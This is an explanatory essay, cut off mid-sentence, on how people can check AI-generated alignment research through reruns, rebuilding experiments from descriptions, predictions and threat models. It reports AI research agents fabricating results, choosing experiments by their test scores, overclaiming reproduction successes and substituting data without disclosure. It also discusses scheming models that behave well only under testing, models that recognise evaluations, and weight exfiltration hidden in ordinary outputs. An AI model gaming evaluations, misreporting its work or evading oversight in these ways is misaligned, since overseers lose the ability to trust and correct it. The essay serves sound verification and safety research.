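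The capability check misses drops smaller than roughly 11 to 13 points, according to the appendix of Chen and colleagues' paper. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. The winning method for reward hacking closed 96% of its safety gap but lowered the mathematics score by 10 points. All of these methods passed the check. The first version of the study claimed that the methods preserved general capability, and the later version more accurately claims that they largely preserve it. Anthropic's summary still describes the methods as working without degrading capabilities, which the check can't establish.

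Abilities that nobody tests could suffer more. In two further experiments, teams of twelve agents spent a week trying to reduce ten kinds of harmful behaviour at once in models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. The easiest way to look safer was to refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The researchers had anticipated this and rejected any model that refused noticeably more harmless requests than the original. On the smaller model, the highest-scoring submission closed 48% of the safety gap but failed this test, and the best one that passed closed 21.6%. Of the 73 submissions they rejected, 69 had refused too many harmless requests. Without this test, they would have chosen a less helpful model and reported a score more than twice as high.

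A monitor built on Claude also read the records of the agents' work in the main experiments and flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. None of the methods the study reports were flagged. The monitor could have missed some cheating. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of it, because Opus 4.8 still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but says future models might not.

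A benchmark score is a proxy even when no one has gamed it. A small model's good score on a deception benchmark, for example, does not establish that a more capable model will be honest on a long task when it could gain from lying. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that all their evaluations, including Petri, are proxies for misalignment in real use. They also note that some failures have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they seemed too minor in weaker models to be worth measuring. Agents of this kind have nothing to optimise where there is no benchmark.

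The scores also measure each model immediately after the agents trained it. Developers may later train a model extensively by reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as writing code, which could undo the improvement. Neither Chen and colleagues nor Anthropic tested whether the gains would last.

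## What repeating an AI's experiment can and cannot show

Scientists normally check an experimental result by repeating the experiment. But "repeating" can mean several kinds of check, and a result can pass one and fail another.

### Four ways to repeat an experiment

Suppose an AI agent trains a probe, a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, to detect when the model is lying. The agent reports that the probe correctly classifies 950 of 1,000 test statements.

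The easiest check is to rerun the agent's code on the same data. If the agent made up the 950, the rerun will probably give another number. But a bug will produce the same wrong number. Perhaps 800 of the test statements were also in the training data by mistake, and the probe memorised them. If it gets those 800 right and 150 of the other 200, every rerun will give 950.

Another researcher could write new code from the paper's description, without using the original code. The new code will probably keep the training and test statements apart, in which case the probe's accuracy will fall to about 75%. Rewriting the code also exposes steps that the paper left out. But the new code still uses the same data, so if most of the false statements contain the word "not", the new probe may learn to detect that word instead of lies.

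Repeating the experiment with new statements or a different language model would expose this kind of overfitting, but it might not expose a wrong interpretation. If researchers always produce lies by instructing the model to lie, the probe may be detecting the instruction, and it will keep working on every dataset and model tested that way.

To find this out, someone has to test the same conclusion by a different method. They could reward the model for misleading a user, without ever telling it to lie, and see whether the probe responds. Agreement between two methods is stronger evidence than agreement between two runs of one method, but it can still mislead if the methods share a flaw. For example, the model may recognise both situations as tests.

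### Rerunning the code

AI agents are now good at rerunning other people's code. The CORE-Bench benchmark tests whether an agent can reproduce a published paper's results using the paper's code and data. Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, report that the best agent completed all 39 tasks in the current version and several others completed 38. They also found that 20 tasks in the original version allowed shortcuts. For example, an agent could get the right number without checking anything by reading it from a file that was already there.

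Even a genuine rerun misses a lot. One AI-written conference paper reports an 85.5% success rate for its system, with success defined as reaching the goal within a set number of steps. The code produced this figure by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85 instead of counting successes, so anyone who reran it would get about 85% and might conclude that the result was sound.

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to check 6,978 numerical claims and figures in 144 AI-written papers. The agent first reads a paper's code, then runs it where reading is not enough. It verified half of the claims, could not check 29%, and classed 21% as fabricated, meaning that the paper doesn't match its code, data or results, whether or not anyone intended to deceive.

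Of the 1,479 fabrications, 1,174 were experiments that the code did not carry out as described, and 99 involved the wrong data. Only 206 were classed as wrong numbers, and most of those already contradicted the saved logs. Some claims in the other two groups may also have had wrong numbers, because the agent labelled each claim by its earliest fault. Still, reading the code exposed far more than running it did. The human experts who checked the agent's work looked only at the claims it had flagged, so these figures give little indication of how many faults it missed.

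Papers from FARS, an automated research system, did best, with the agent verifying 98% of the claims in a sample of 30 papers. But a paper can report its numbers accurately and still be a poor test of its hypothesis. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *FARS*, collected 282 reviews of the system's papers from volunteer researchers, who repeatedly criticised narrow experiments and weak methods, and also raised integrity problems.

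### Rebuilding from the description

AI agents do much worse when they have to rebuild parts of an experiment than when they can use the original materials. In *RECLAIM*, Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues (2026) gave four AI models 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025, a leading machine-learning conference. For each paper, they set in advance which number the agent had to reproduce and how closely. The best success rate was 41% on papers whose researchers had released code, data and trained models, 27% where the agent had to train the model itself, and 15% where it also had to write the code.

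The 41% is well below the near-perfect scores on CORE-Bench, but CORE-Bench uses only papers whose code is known to run. RECLAIM also left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, so its figures don't show what the strongest agents could do.

The Gradient's *Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning* reports that a human researcher, Edward Raff, tried to reproduce 255 machine-learning papers without using their code and succeeded with 162, or 64%. He chose different papers and worked under different conditions, so the gap between 64% and 15% is only a rough guide.

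What a failed reproduction means depends on how often the person or agent attempting it would succeed with a sound result. Suppose 80% of a set of results are sound, and the unsound ones never reproduce. If an agent succeeds with 15% of sound results, then after a failure the probability that a result is sound falls only from 80% to

(0.8 × 0.85) / (0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2) ≈ 77%.

If the agent can reproduce 95% of sound results, a failure lowers the probability that the paper's result is sound to 17%. A failure by a weak agent is almost no evidence against a paper, although its successes still count as evidence for one.

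In 76 of RECLAIM's 400 attempts, the agent followed the paper's method faithfully but got a different number. Salunkhe and colleagues can't tell whether the agent, the hardware, random variation or the original paper caused the difference, because no human has reproduced the same papers on the same machines.

The agents' own reports are not enough to show whether they succeeded. They claimed 128 successes, but an auditor (Claude Sonnet 5, reading the logs and outputs) confirmed 73. One model claimed 43 successes when the auditor confirmed 10, and another claimed 19 when the auditor confirmed 27.

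It also matters who chooses what to reproduce. In *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, Hans and Bilionis (2026) had an agent turn each paper's claims into a list of targets and then try to match them. According to *Replicating ML Papers with Agents*, a summary of their work, the agent matched all 158 targets in twelve runs on four papers. But different runs split the same paper into different targets, so the agent partly chose what it was tested on.

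In the largest attempt so far, a 19-day event run by the company Hugging Face, 1,221 people used coding agents to examine 2,226 papers from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. Abid reports in *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* that automated judging found at least one verified claim in 51% of the papers and at least one false or contested claim in 23%. Independent teams got conflicting results for 242 papers, so someone has to check the reproductions too.

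### The best of 150

A rerun starts from the result the producer chose to report, and this choice can make the result look better than it is even when nobody cheats.

Suppose agents try 150 training methods, none of which has any effect, on a model that answers 50% of questions correctly. Each measured score has a standard error of 2.5 percentage points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the chance that a given score is less than 2.6 standard errors too high is 99.53%. The chance that this is true of all 150 is 0.9953¹⁵⁰, or about 49%. So there is about a 51% chance that the best score is at least 2.6 standard errors too high. On average, it is too high by about the same amount, which makes the winning method appear to score about 56.5%. Anyone who tests that method alone for statistical significance will get a p-value of about 0.01 and may conclude that it works.

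Rerunning the code with the same settings gives 56.5% again. Training the model again from a different random starting point removes only some of the luck. If half of the variance came from the training run and half from the choice of test questions, the expected score falls to about 53.25%, because the test still uses the questions that happened to favor the winner. With a new training run and new questions, the expected score is 50%, as long as nobody uses the new questions to choose again.

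Each winning score that Chen and colleagues reported was also the best of roughly 150. The figure of 2.6 doesn't estimate the bias in those scores, because some of the methods had real effects and the agents built on one another's work.

Some automated research systems select results in this way by design. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two of them, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on an invented pattern-recognition task that could not have been in their training data. Neither system trained on the test data, but both could see the test scores when choosing which experiments to report, and they favoured experiments that did well on the test even when the training or validation results were weak. Both also sometimes made up a new dataset or used only part of the one they were given, without mentioning this in the papers they wrote.

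A reader of the finished paper is unlikely to notice such faults. When Luo and colleagues asked a language model to detect them from the paper alone, it was right 51% of the time, about chance. When it also had the logs and code, it was right 74% of the time.

### What replication found in human research

Selection distorts human research too. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, published the results of repeating 100 experiments from leading psychology journals with new participants. Statistically significant effects appeared in 97% of the original studies but only 36% of the repetitions, and effects in the repetitions were on average about half as large.

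Some of the 64% of original findings that failed to repeat may still be true, because a repetition can miss a real effect by chance or because its participants or procedures differ in some way that matters. But if the original effects had been measured without bias, the new ones should have been larger about as often as smaller. Instead they were generally smaller, as one would expect if journals mostly published the experiments that happened to come out well. The papers had all passed peer review, and rereading them or rerunning the statistics on the original data would not have revealed the problem.

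Psychologists increasingly respond by fixing the analysis in advance, a practice called preregistration. This also removes a second kind of selection, within a single experiment. An agent that tests only one method but can choose among five benchmarks, five rules for discarding unclear answers and six scoring formulas has 150 possible analyses. Picking the best result again biases the estimate upward, though usually by less than 2.6 standard errors, because the analyses all use the same experiment and their errors overlap. Requiring the agent to commit to one analysis before seeing any results removes this bias.

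Choosing the best of 150 methods biases the result, even if the analysis of each method was preregistered. To correct this, the plan must also require a single test of the chosen method on fresh data. Preregistration is also easier for an AI to evade than for a psychologist. Recruiting a few hundred participants in secret is difficult, but an agent can run a small experiment in minutes and then register the result as a prediction. A registered plan is therefore convincing only alongside a full record of runs that the agent can't edit.

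### Papers that rerun perfectly

An experiment can also be honest, repeatable and free of selection, and still fail to answer the question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, using two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS but not yet made public. They gave each paper's central question to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate computing budget. Each paper's original researchers then reviewed the agent's version.

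One question was how to describe and control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables of data is given data unlike its training data. The agents did all of the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments, and wrote complete papers, with code to reproduce every result. Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. When subagents invented results, the main agent caught the errors before the final draft.

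The reviewers rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the personas paper scored 2 and the other scored 1.

The agent working on tables tried several ways of using the model's internal activity to detect unfamiliar data. When these failed, it concluded that no such signal would help. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this "a huge leap". Rerunning the experiments would confirm that each method failed, but it would not support the general conclusion. The agent had also tested mostly on artificially altered data and used real examples only in a final set of experiments.

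Repeating a small experiment that found no effect can create false confidence. Suppose a detector works, but an experiment of this size would show that only 20% of the time. Three independent repetitions would all come out negative 51% of the time (0.8³), and a reader might take them as strong evidence that the detector doesn't work. The same problem affects any safety test that looks for a rare behaviour with too few attempts.

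The personas paper had a different weakness. Its agent found that training a model to adopt certain traits did not change its behaviour in untrained situations, and got the same result on several sizes of one model and on a second model family. But the reviewer, David Africa, thought the agent had apparently hand-picked its main traits and used a measure that might be circular. The agent's own AI reviewer made a related complaint, that if a model learns only a harmless tone, it is almost true by definition that it won't start taking harmful actions. A result of that kind will hold on other models too, but we learn little from it.

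More time would probably not have helped. Both agents spent less than half their model budget. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised the design, the agents mostly added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again.

Several features of the study limit how far its findings from two papers can be generalised. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. The organisers acknowledge that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A software fault also repeatedly reset the agents' sessions. Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tables experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software and saw most of the same failings, though this agent did find a real dataset to work with. It also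 registered its hypotheses and reported a negative result honestly, but these good practices were not enough to produce a good paper. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because the company had deliberately limited its abilities in frontier AI research.

### Why alignment results are hard to repeat

Many alignment experiments use models that outsiders can't fully examine. If a company lets the public send questions to a model but keeps its weights private, other researchers can repeat tests of its answers but not tests that read or change its internal activity. One participant in the Hugging Face event chose a paper about using probes to find deception in models trained by reinforcement learning. JIghomena records in *ICML 2026 Open Reproduction Challenge* that the attempt consisted of sending five mathematics problems to Claude Haiku 4.5,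 which solved two. The attempt used no probes, so it could not have verified anything about them. The logbook lists two toy-scale tests and no verified claims.

The reproduction benchmarks mostly avoid this difficulty. Salunkhe and colleagues excluded papers that depend on a paid or closed service, which removed 15 candidates during their final audit. This keeps the comparison fair and limits the cost, but it means RECLAIM's success rates don't cover much of the research on the most capable models.

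Outsiders may also lack access to the model they need, because companies withdraw old models and may never release the intermediate versions on which they run their most relevant experiments. For example, repeating Anthropic's trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 would have required that version. Outsiders could train another model on the same data, but a different result would not show that Anthropic's was wrong.

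Small experiments can cost little to repeat. An attempt in RECLAIM cost about $12 on average, and the agents usually stopped long before using up their computing time. But Salunkhe and colleagues chose the cheapest experiment that would support each paper's main claim, and left out anything that needed more than 96 hours on a single high-end processor. An experiment that requires training a leading model from scratch would cost far more, and in practice only a few companies could repeat it.

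Even with full access, researchers have to decide what counts as the same result. If a training method reduces deception in one model but not in another, the original finding may have been a fluke, or the method may work only on the first model. Repeating the experiment several times on the first model, with new training runs and new test questions, can separate these explanations. If the effect keeps appearing, it is real, but developers still can't assume it will appear in the model they want to deploy.

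## Predictions, and claims about systems that cannot yet be tested

A repeated experiment shows what happens under conditions researchers have already tried. To know what will happen under new conditions, they need a theory, which they can test by recording its predictions before anyone knows the results. This works even if they distrust the theory's author, because they can check its predictions against the results.

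### Predictions that could easily have failed

In 1818 Augustin Fresnel entered a competition at the French Academy of Sciences with a theory that light is a wave. Siméon Poisson, a judge who did not believe the theory, worked out that it predicted a bright spot in the middle of a round disc's shadow, which he thought absurd. François Arago did the experiment and found the spot. Nobody had to trust Fresnel, because an opponent had derived the prediction and anyone with a small lamp and a disc could check it.

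The philosopher Deborah Mayo calls a test of a claim severe if the claim would probably have failed had it been false. The bright spot was a severe test because the rival theory, that light consists of particles, gave no reason to expect it. But the result did not support Fresnel's belief that the waves travelled through the aether, which does not exist, because the prediction did not depend on that belief.

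Bayes' rule shows how much a prediction can earn. Suppose an AI proposes a theory of why models lie, and people give it a 10% chance of being right. The theory predicts that a change to the training data will cut a model's rate of lying from 30% to between 10% and 12%. If the theory is right, the result has an 80% chance of landing in that range, and if it is wrong, a 5% chance. A success raises the theory's probability to

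(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 64%.

If the AI had predicted only that lying would fall, and half of all such changes reduce lying anyway, a success would raise the probability that its theory is true to 18% at most. How much a successful prediction supports a theory therefore depends heavily on how often a false theory would have succeeded. People have to estimate this without the AI's help, for example by testing how well a crude forecasting rule does.

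A correct prediction also supports a theory only if the theory helped to produce it. Ning, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Credit*, had a language model explain how a planned change to a machine-learning system should affect its results, then compared forecasts made with and without the explanation. In 72 experiments on predicting the biological activity of chemicals, the average error was 0.0206 without an explanation, 0.0204 with one, and 0.0202 with an explanation written for a different run of the same experiment. Both kinds of explanation reduced the differences between repeated forecasts by about 60%, so they made the forecasts more consistent but not detectably more accurate. In a separate check, the forecasts did improve when the researchers supplied a mechanism they knew to be correct, so the forecaster could use a good explanation.

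### How well AI systems forecast AI experiments

In *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025), Wen, Si and colleagues took pairs of competing ideas from published papers, such as two ways of jailbreaking a model, and asked language models which idea had scored better. GPT-4.1 was right about 52% of the time, close to chance. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, it was right on 77% of 1,585 new ones. On 45 pairs about language processing, the trained system got 29 right and a majority vote of five experts got 22. Random guessing would get at least 29 right about 4% of the time, so the system probably has some skill, but it beat the experts by only seven pairs. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports 77.1% accuracy for a much smaller model, with 8 billion parameters.

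Predicting the size of a result is harder than predicting which option will do best. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments designed by AI agents and human experts, given the earlier scores from the same series. The study divides each error by the average change between those earlier scores, so if they had been changing by 4 points at a time and a prediction was off by 2, the error is 0.5. Predicting that the last score will repeat gives an average error of 0.608. Even a perfect forecaster would have an error of at least about 0.211, because the same experiment gives slightly different results each time it is run. The best models' average error is about halfway between these two figures.

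AI models predict experimental results much better when they have records of past experiments. In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 ranked proposed changes to AI systems by how much it expected them to help. The average rank correlation between its predictions and the real results was 0.51, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no relationship. This rose to 0.77 when the model was given records of earlier experiments on the same system. Two standard statistical methods using the same records averaged 0.56 and 0.60.

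A harder test, on a different group of five systems, used records only from other systems. These records raised Claude's correlation from 0.63 to 0.73, while the statistical methods reached only 0.36 and 0.25. One of those methods predicted that a variant of Muon, an algorithm for adjusting a network's weights, would improve a model because similar changes had helped elsewhere. But this model already used Muon, and the variant made it worse. All five systems trained small models, with 100 to 190 million parameters, so the study shows that experience can carry over between training recipes, but it does not show that this holds for much larger models.

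Forecasters also need to know when they are likely to be wrong. For 144 of the experiments that Ning and colleagues studied, the model gave ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time, but they did so only about half the time. *SciPredict* (2026), which covers the natural sciences, found that models were right 14% to 26% of the time and experts about 20%. The experts were right on 80% of the questions they considered most predictable and 5% of those they considered least predictable. The models' confidence did not track their accuracy in this way.

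The most relevant study for alignment is *Alignment Forecasting* (Chen, Lee and colleagues, 2026). It tests forecasts of whether training a particular model on particular data will noticeably increase a failure such as deception. It scores them by AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a random case where the failure increased than to a random case where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and leading language models scored between 0.48 and 0.65 when simply asked for a forecast.

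A purpose-built forecaster scored 0.80 when tested on new data and the five most capable of the study's 17 models, after learning from the other twelve. An AI first reads the training data and rates how strongly and broadly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple statistical formula then combines these ratings with how often the failure usually occurs and how the model behaved before training. The forecaster did better than language models that were given the results of training weaker models on the same data.

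This result is encouraging for extrapolating to stronger models, but the step up to the test models was small. The five test models included one with only 9 billion parameters, and the study measured failures with multiple-choice questions. When the researchers used the forecasts to remove harmful training examples, the models usually did better on those questions, but an audit of one model's behaviour in conversation found no clear benefit.

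A good record on such questions is some reason to trust an AI on similar ones. Bowkis and colleagues consider whether an AI trained to predict the results of existing honesty tests might learn enough to design a better one. They object that the training would be only as good as the tests. Another problem is that a scheming AI could predict many checkable results accurately to gain people's trust, then mislead them about one they can't check.

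### Three thousand trials without a failure

The most important claims in alignment concern systems more capable than any that people have tested, in situations where nobody could undo a failure. Without a reliable theory of such systems, developers have to reason from tests of existing systems.

Suppose a model gets through 3,000 test conversations without a dangerous failure. If its true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. For p = 0.1%, that is

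0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05.

If a model has no failures in 3,000 trials, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 0.1%, because a model with a rate of 0.1% or more would pass every trial at most about 5% of the time. In general, n trials without a failure give a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n on the failure rate.

That 0.1% bound still allows a lot of failures. A model that has a million conversations a day could fail almost 1,000 times a day without exceeding it, and establishing a bound of one in a million would take about three million trials without a failure. The trials also may not be independent. If the 3,000 conversations are 100 repeats of each of 30 scenarios, and the model always does the same thing in the same scenario, the testers effectively have 30 trials and the bound is about 10%. If their grader notices only half of all failures, the original bound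 doubles to 0.2%.

More trials can fix the first of these problems, and better tests can fix the others. But the bound applies only to situations like those in the sample. Suppose 1% of the situations a model meets after release are unlike any in the sample, and it fails in all of that 1%. Its overall failure rate is then at least 1%, ten times the bound, even though the statistics are correct.

### Where the inference breaks

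Whether 3,000 clean trials are a severe test depends on which alternative they are meant to rule out. A model that failed at random 1% of the time would have less than a one-in-a-trillion chance of passing them all. But a model that behaves well until it can gain something by misbehaving might pass every time, so the result would do nothing to rule it out.

A model may change its behaviour because it gains a new capability. A model that can't find security flaws will never use one to escape from a test environment, whatever its aims. Bowkis and colleagues expect more capable models to have more harmful strategies available to them. For example, a very capable model might learn to influence how training changes it.

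Such abilities may also arrive sooner than past trends suggest. Jaffe and Sherburn measured how efficiently models use computing time when they choose which experiments to run. This efficiency doubled about every 14 months until December 2025 and every 3 months after that. Over nine months, it would grow 1.6-fold on the old trend and 8-fold on the new one. The models' final scores, regardless of how much computing time they used, showed no clear break in trend, so forecasts of even a measurable ability depend on which measure researchers extrapolate.

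A model's opportunities can change while its abilities stay the same. A company might connect it to internal servers, run thousands of copies at once or ask it to help train its successor. Earlier tests in which the model had nothing to gain from misbehaving are weak evidence of how it will behave after such a change.

The model may also recognise that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 language models whether records of conversations and coding sessions came from tests or real use. The models' AUROC scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than that company's older ones, and Claude Opus 4.6 did best. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released more capable models.

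These scores measure what a model can do when asked. They do not show whether it considers unprompted that it might be in a test, or whether doing so changes its behaviour. Li and colleagues also have to assume that the models answer honestly, since a model could hide this ability by giving wrong answers on purpose. However, there is other evidence that recognising a test affects behaviour. Several groups have altered the internal activity associated with this recognition in language models and found that safety-related behaviour changed.

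A scheming model could behave well whenever it was in doubt and misbehave only when it was confident that the situation was real, so it would not need to classify every case correctly. If it mistook one test in 10,000 for real use, it would have a 74% chance of getting through 3,000 tests without a failure, but if it mistook one in 100, the testers would almost certainly catch it. Making tests more realistic can therefore change passing them from very weak evidence into strong evidence, but the testers need to know how often the tests fool the model.

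### The first critical attempt

A central argument of Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2022 essay *AGI Ruin* is that alignment methods must work on the first critical attempt, under conditions in which nobody has tested them. People can learn from the failures of weak AI systems because they survive them, but at some level of ability, a misaligned system could kill everyone. Developers therefore can't train a system to be safe at that level by letting it fail and correcting it. They have to develop their methods on weaker systems and hope that the methods carry over, but Yudkowsky expects many of the most serious problems to appear only at the dangerous level.

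Yudkowsky thinks researchers could probably solve alignment if they had unlimited attempts, as scientists usually do. His conclusion depends on a fairly sharp difference between the systems researchers can learn from and the first one that could do irreversible harm.

Charlie Griffin of the AI Security Institute calls tasks "unsafe to verify" when the most informative test is dangerous. In *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, he describes a trade-off between direct feedback and safe feedback. For example, testing a drug on cells in a dish is safe but may not show how it affects people, while giving it to patients shows this but may kill them.

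Griffin argues that researchers who make AI more capable face an easier version of this trade-off. They could train an AI to make money with a simulated trading account, then with a real one, and finally by running a company. Each stage is more realistic and puts more money at risk, but even a large loss is survivable. Vague tasks, such as writing a good document on company culture, eventually affect profits too. In alignment, failing the direct test may not be survivable, and safe tests, such as asking people whether the research looks good, may not measure what matters. Griffin therefore worries that automated alignment research could fall behind capabilities research even if alignment is solvable in principle.

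People have occasionally had to rely on a prediction of this kind. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists considered whether the explosion could ignite the atmosphere. They could not test this safely, so they calculated that the reaction would lose energy faster than it produced it. A reader of Griffin's note recalls the episode because the army had to take the physicists' word for the calculation. But the physicists had a theory that had passed severe tests in the laboratory. Alignment researchers have no theory of comparable reliability, and the systems they study, unlike nitrogen, may recognise a test and behave differently during it.

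### Test models, stand-in judges and small steps

Researchers can narrow the gap by building deliberately misaligned models, called model organisms after the mice and flies used in biology. For example, they can train a small model to pursue a hidden goal, then ask another team to find it. Because the researchers know what the goal is, this can be a severe test of the other team's methods. If the team detects all of 60 such models, its miss rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence.

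As with the 3,000 conversations, that figure applies only to models like those in the sample. To rely on it for a future system, developers must assume that accidental misalignment resembles the kind researchers put in on purpose, and that a more capable model would not hide it better. Bowkis and colleagues count the relevance of a model organism among the judgements that remain difficult even after people break a safety question into smaller parts. A failure is easier to interpret, because if a method can't find a hidden goal in a weak model, nobody should expect it to work on a strong one.

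Another approach is to test supervision with weaker judges. Researchers can't yet observe people supervising an AI much more capable than they are, but they can ask non-experts to judge work in an unfamiliar field with an AI's help, then have experts check the judgements. The weak-to-strong experiments similarly use a small model as the supervisor. Bowkis and colleagues also suggest using research problems that people solved after an AI's training data ended, so that the answers are known but the AI has not seen them.

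These experiments can show which forms of help improve a weak judge's decisions. Applying the results to superhuman AI requires assuming that the gap between a non-expert and an expert is like the gap between an expert and the AI. Carlsmith doubts that current techniques could help ordinary online workers evaluate new research in string theory, a subject that at least some people understand. With a superhuman AI, there might be no expert to check the judges' decisions.

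The most direct reply to Yudkowsky is that developers can increase AI capabilities in small steps. Another reader of Griffin's note points out that AI progress has been rapid but fairly continuous, and that companies now release models more often, with smaller differences between them. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, what people learned from the last one should mostly still apply. For instance, the training methods that Anthropic's agents found still worked on somewhat larger models.

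A small increase in a model's ability can cause a large change in its behaviour. For example, a model that has always been slightly too weak to escape may become able to after a slight improvement. Errors can also build up. If each new generation has a 2% chance of a serious mistake that nobody notices, the chance of at least one in 30 generations is about 45%. Dividing one large step into ten small ones reduces the total risk only if each small step has less than about a tenth of the original risk.

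Developers could partly test whether steps are small enough by predicting each new model's behaviour before they train it. If they recorded precise predictions and got them right for several generations, especially where a simple extrapolation would have been wrong, they would have good evidence about the next small step. But that evidence would still come from models that either could not do irreversible harm or could have done it and did not.

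## Conceptual claims that no proof or experiment settles

Developers can check a prediction about their next model once the model exists. But before then, they rely on some claims that no one can test in time, such as the claim that a list of dangers is complete.

### Conceptual research and conceptual thinking

Carlsmith calls research conceptual when neither the available tests nor formal methods help much in evaluating it. His main examples are philosophy, futurism (forecasting the long-term future) and some kinds of political debate. People weigh the arguments and reach different views, but no later result shows who was right. Sometimes the answer does come, but too late, as when people must decide whether to act on a forecast before events show whether it was correct.

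The definition concerns how people evaluate research, not how much thought went into it. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual advance, but it was not conceptual research in this sense because it made testable predictions. It predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend starlight twice as much as Newton's theory implied, and astronomers measured the bending during an eclipse in 1919.

Carlsmith's examples of conceptual alignment research include identifying threats, formalising ideas such as agency, and judging methods that nobody can test yet. Such work can become empirical. For example, researchers once discussed deceptive AI almost entirely in theory, but can now run experiments on some of the same questions.

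In the comments on his essay, one reader argued that ordinary science also depends heavily on conceptual work. The reader had found two figures for how long nerve cells take to reabsorb certain chemical signals, about 1 millisecond and about 10. The reader thought the first experiment had actually measured how quickly the chemical left the gap between cells, mostly by drifting away, and that researchers had wrongly assumed it was being reabsorbed. Repeating both experiments would confirm both numbers, but it wouldn't reveal this mistake to someone who never questioned what the first experiment measured.

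Carlsmith agreed that scientists need this kind of thinking, but replied that once an AI proposes the explanation, people can probably test it. For example, they could block reabsorption with a drug and see whether the gap still clears in a millisecond.

The reader accepted that people can usually verify a flaw once an AI points it out. It is harder to verify an AI's report that a paper is missing nothing important. People can check that 8053 is prime by trying to divide it by smaller primes, but they have no comparable list of possible omissions to work through. Carlsmith answered that, if the AI isn't scheming, he doesn't see why this is very different from asking it for a better neural network design. People can measure whether the design it suggests is an improvement, even though they can't know what it failed to suggest.

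That reply is persuasive when an omission only slows people down. A company that misses a better design still has a working model, but a safety reviewer who misses a flaw may approve a dangerous model. Carlsmith's essay makes a similar point about the stakes. Measuring how often an AI misses known flaws would partly address this problem. Researchers could give it papers whose errors became known only after its training data ended, and compare it with human reviewers who had not heard of the errors.

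### Does a definition capture honesty?

Suppose an AI proposes that a model is honest if it never asserts anything it believes to be false. A used-car dealer's chatbot knows that a car has been in a crash. When a buyer asks about accidents, the chatbot replies, "The last owner never reported one." This is true, so the chatbot is honest under this definition, but most people would say it deceived the buyer.

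The AI then proposes that a model is honest if its answers bring the listener's beliefs about the matter they care about closer to the truth. The chatbot now fails, as it should. But suppose a nervous passenger wants to know how safe an airline is, and asks whether it has ever had a fatal crash. It had one, 40 years ago. The real risk on a flight is 1 in 10 million, and the passenger believes it is 1 in 100,000. Hearing the truth would raise the passenger's estimate to 1 in 1,000. Hearing a false "no" would lower it to 1 in a million, which is closer to the real figure. The second definition therefore counts the lie as honest and the truth as dishonest.

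People can check how each definition classifies each case, and a proof assistant could check theorems that use either one. If an AI proved that a training method always produces models that satisfy the first definition, the proof assistant would accept the proof, but the chatbot could still mislead car buyers. People have to judge for themselves whether the chatbot's answer was dishonest, and whether a third definition is right or has a counterexample nobody has thought of yet.

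A counterexample to a conceptual claim can take a long time to appear. Many philosophers had assumed that knowledge is justified true belief until Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963, in a paper of about three pages. Most philosophers accepted the counterexamples, but they still disagree about what should replace the definition.

### Has a threat model left something out?

A threat model is an account of what could go wrong and how. Suppose a company wants to stop an AI from copying its own weights to an outside computer. An AI researcher lists 20 routes, including the network connection, a bribed employee and a stolen laptop. The company can test its defences against many of them.

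People can also check a proposed addition to the list. Suppose someone suggests that the model could leak its weights by hiding them in its ordinary answers, one bit per token. If the weights take up a terabyte, or 8 trillion bits, leaking them all would take about 22 years at a billion tokens a day, or 80 days at 100 billion. The company can use this calculation to decide when to worry about this route, but only after someone has thought of the route.

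To estimate how many routes are missing, a second researcher can make a list independently. If each list has 20 routes and 16 are on both, the second researcher found 80% of the first researcher's routes. If the second researcher also found 80% of all the routes, there are 20 / 0.8 = 25 in total. The two lists together contain 24, so about one is missing from both.

But this estimate assumes that the two researchers are equally likely to think of any route, and that one finding a route doesn't change the chance that the other will. If both are copies of the same AI, they will probably think of the same routes and miss the same ones. If they produced identical lists of 20, the estimate would be that no routes were missing, however many there were. Using different models and people helps, but someone still has to judge how different their blind spots are.

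### Does the experiment bear on the real model?

Suppose a test flags 95% of the models that researchers have deliberately given a hidden goal and 5% of harmless ones. Other teams can repeat the experiment and check both figures. Developers then run the test on a new model that they think has a 20% chance of hiding a goal, and the test does not flag it.

If the test works equally well on hidden goals that arise by accident, the probability of a hidden goal falls to

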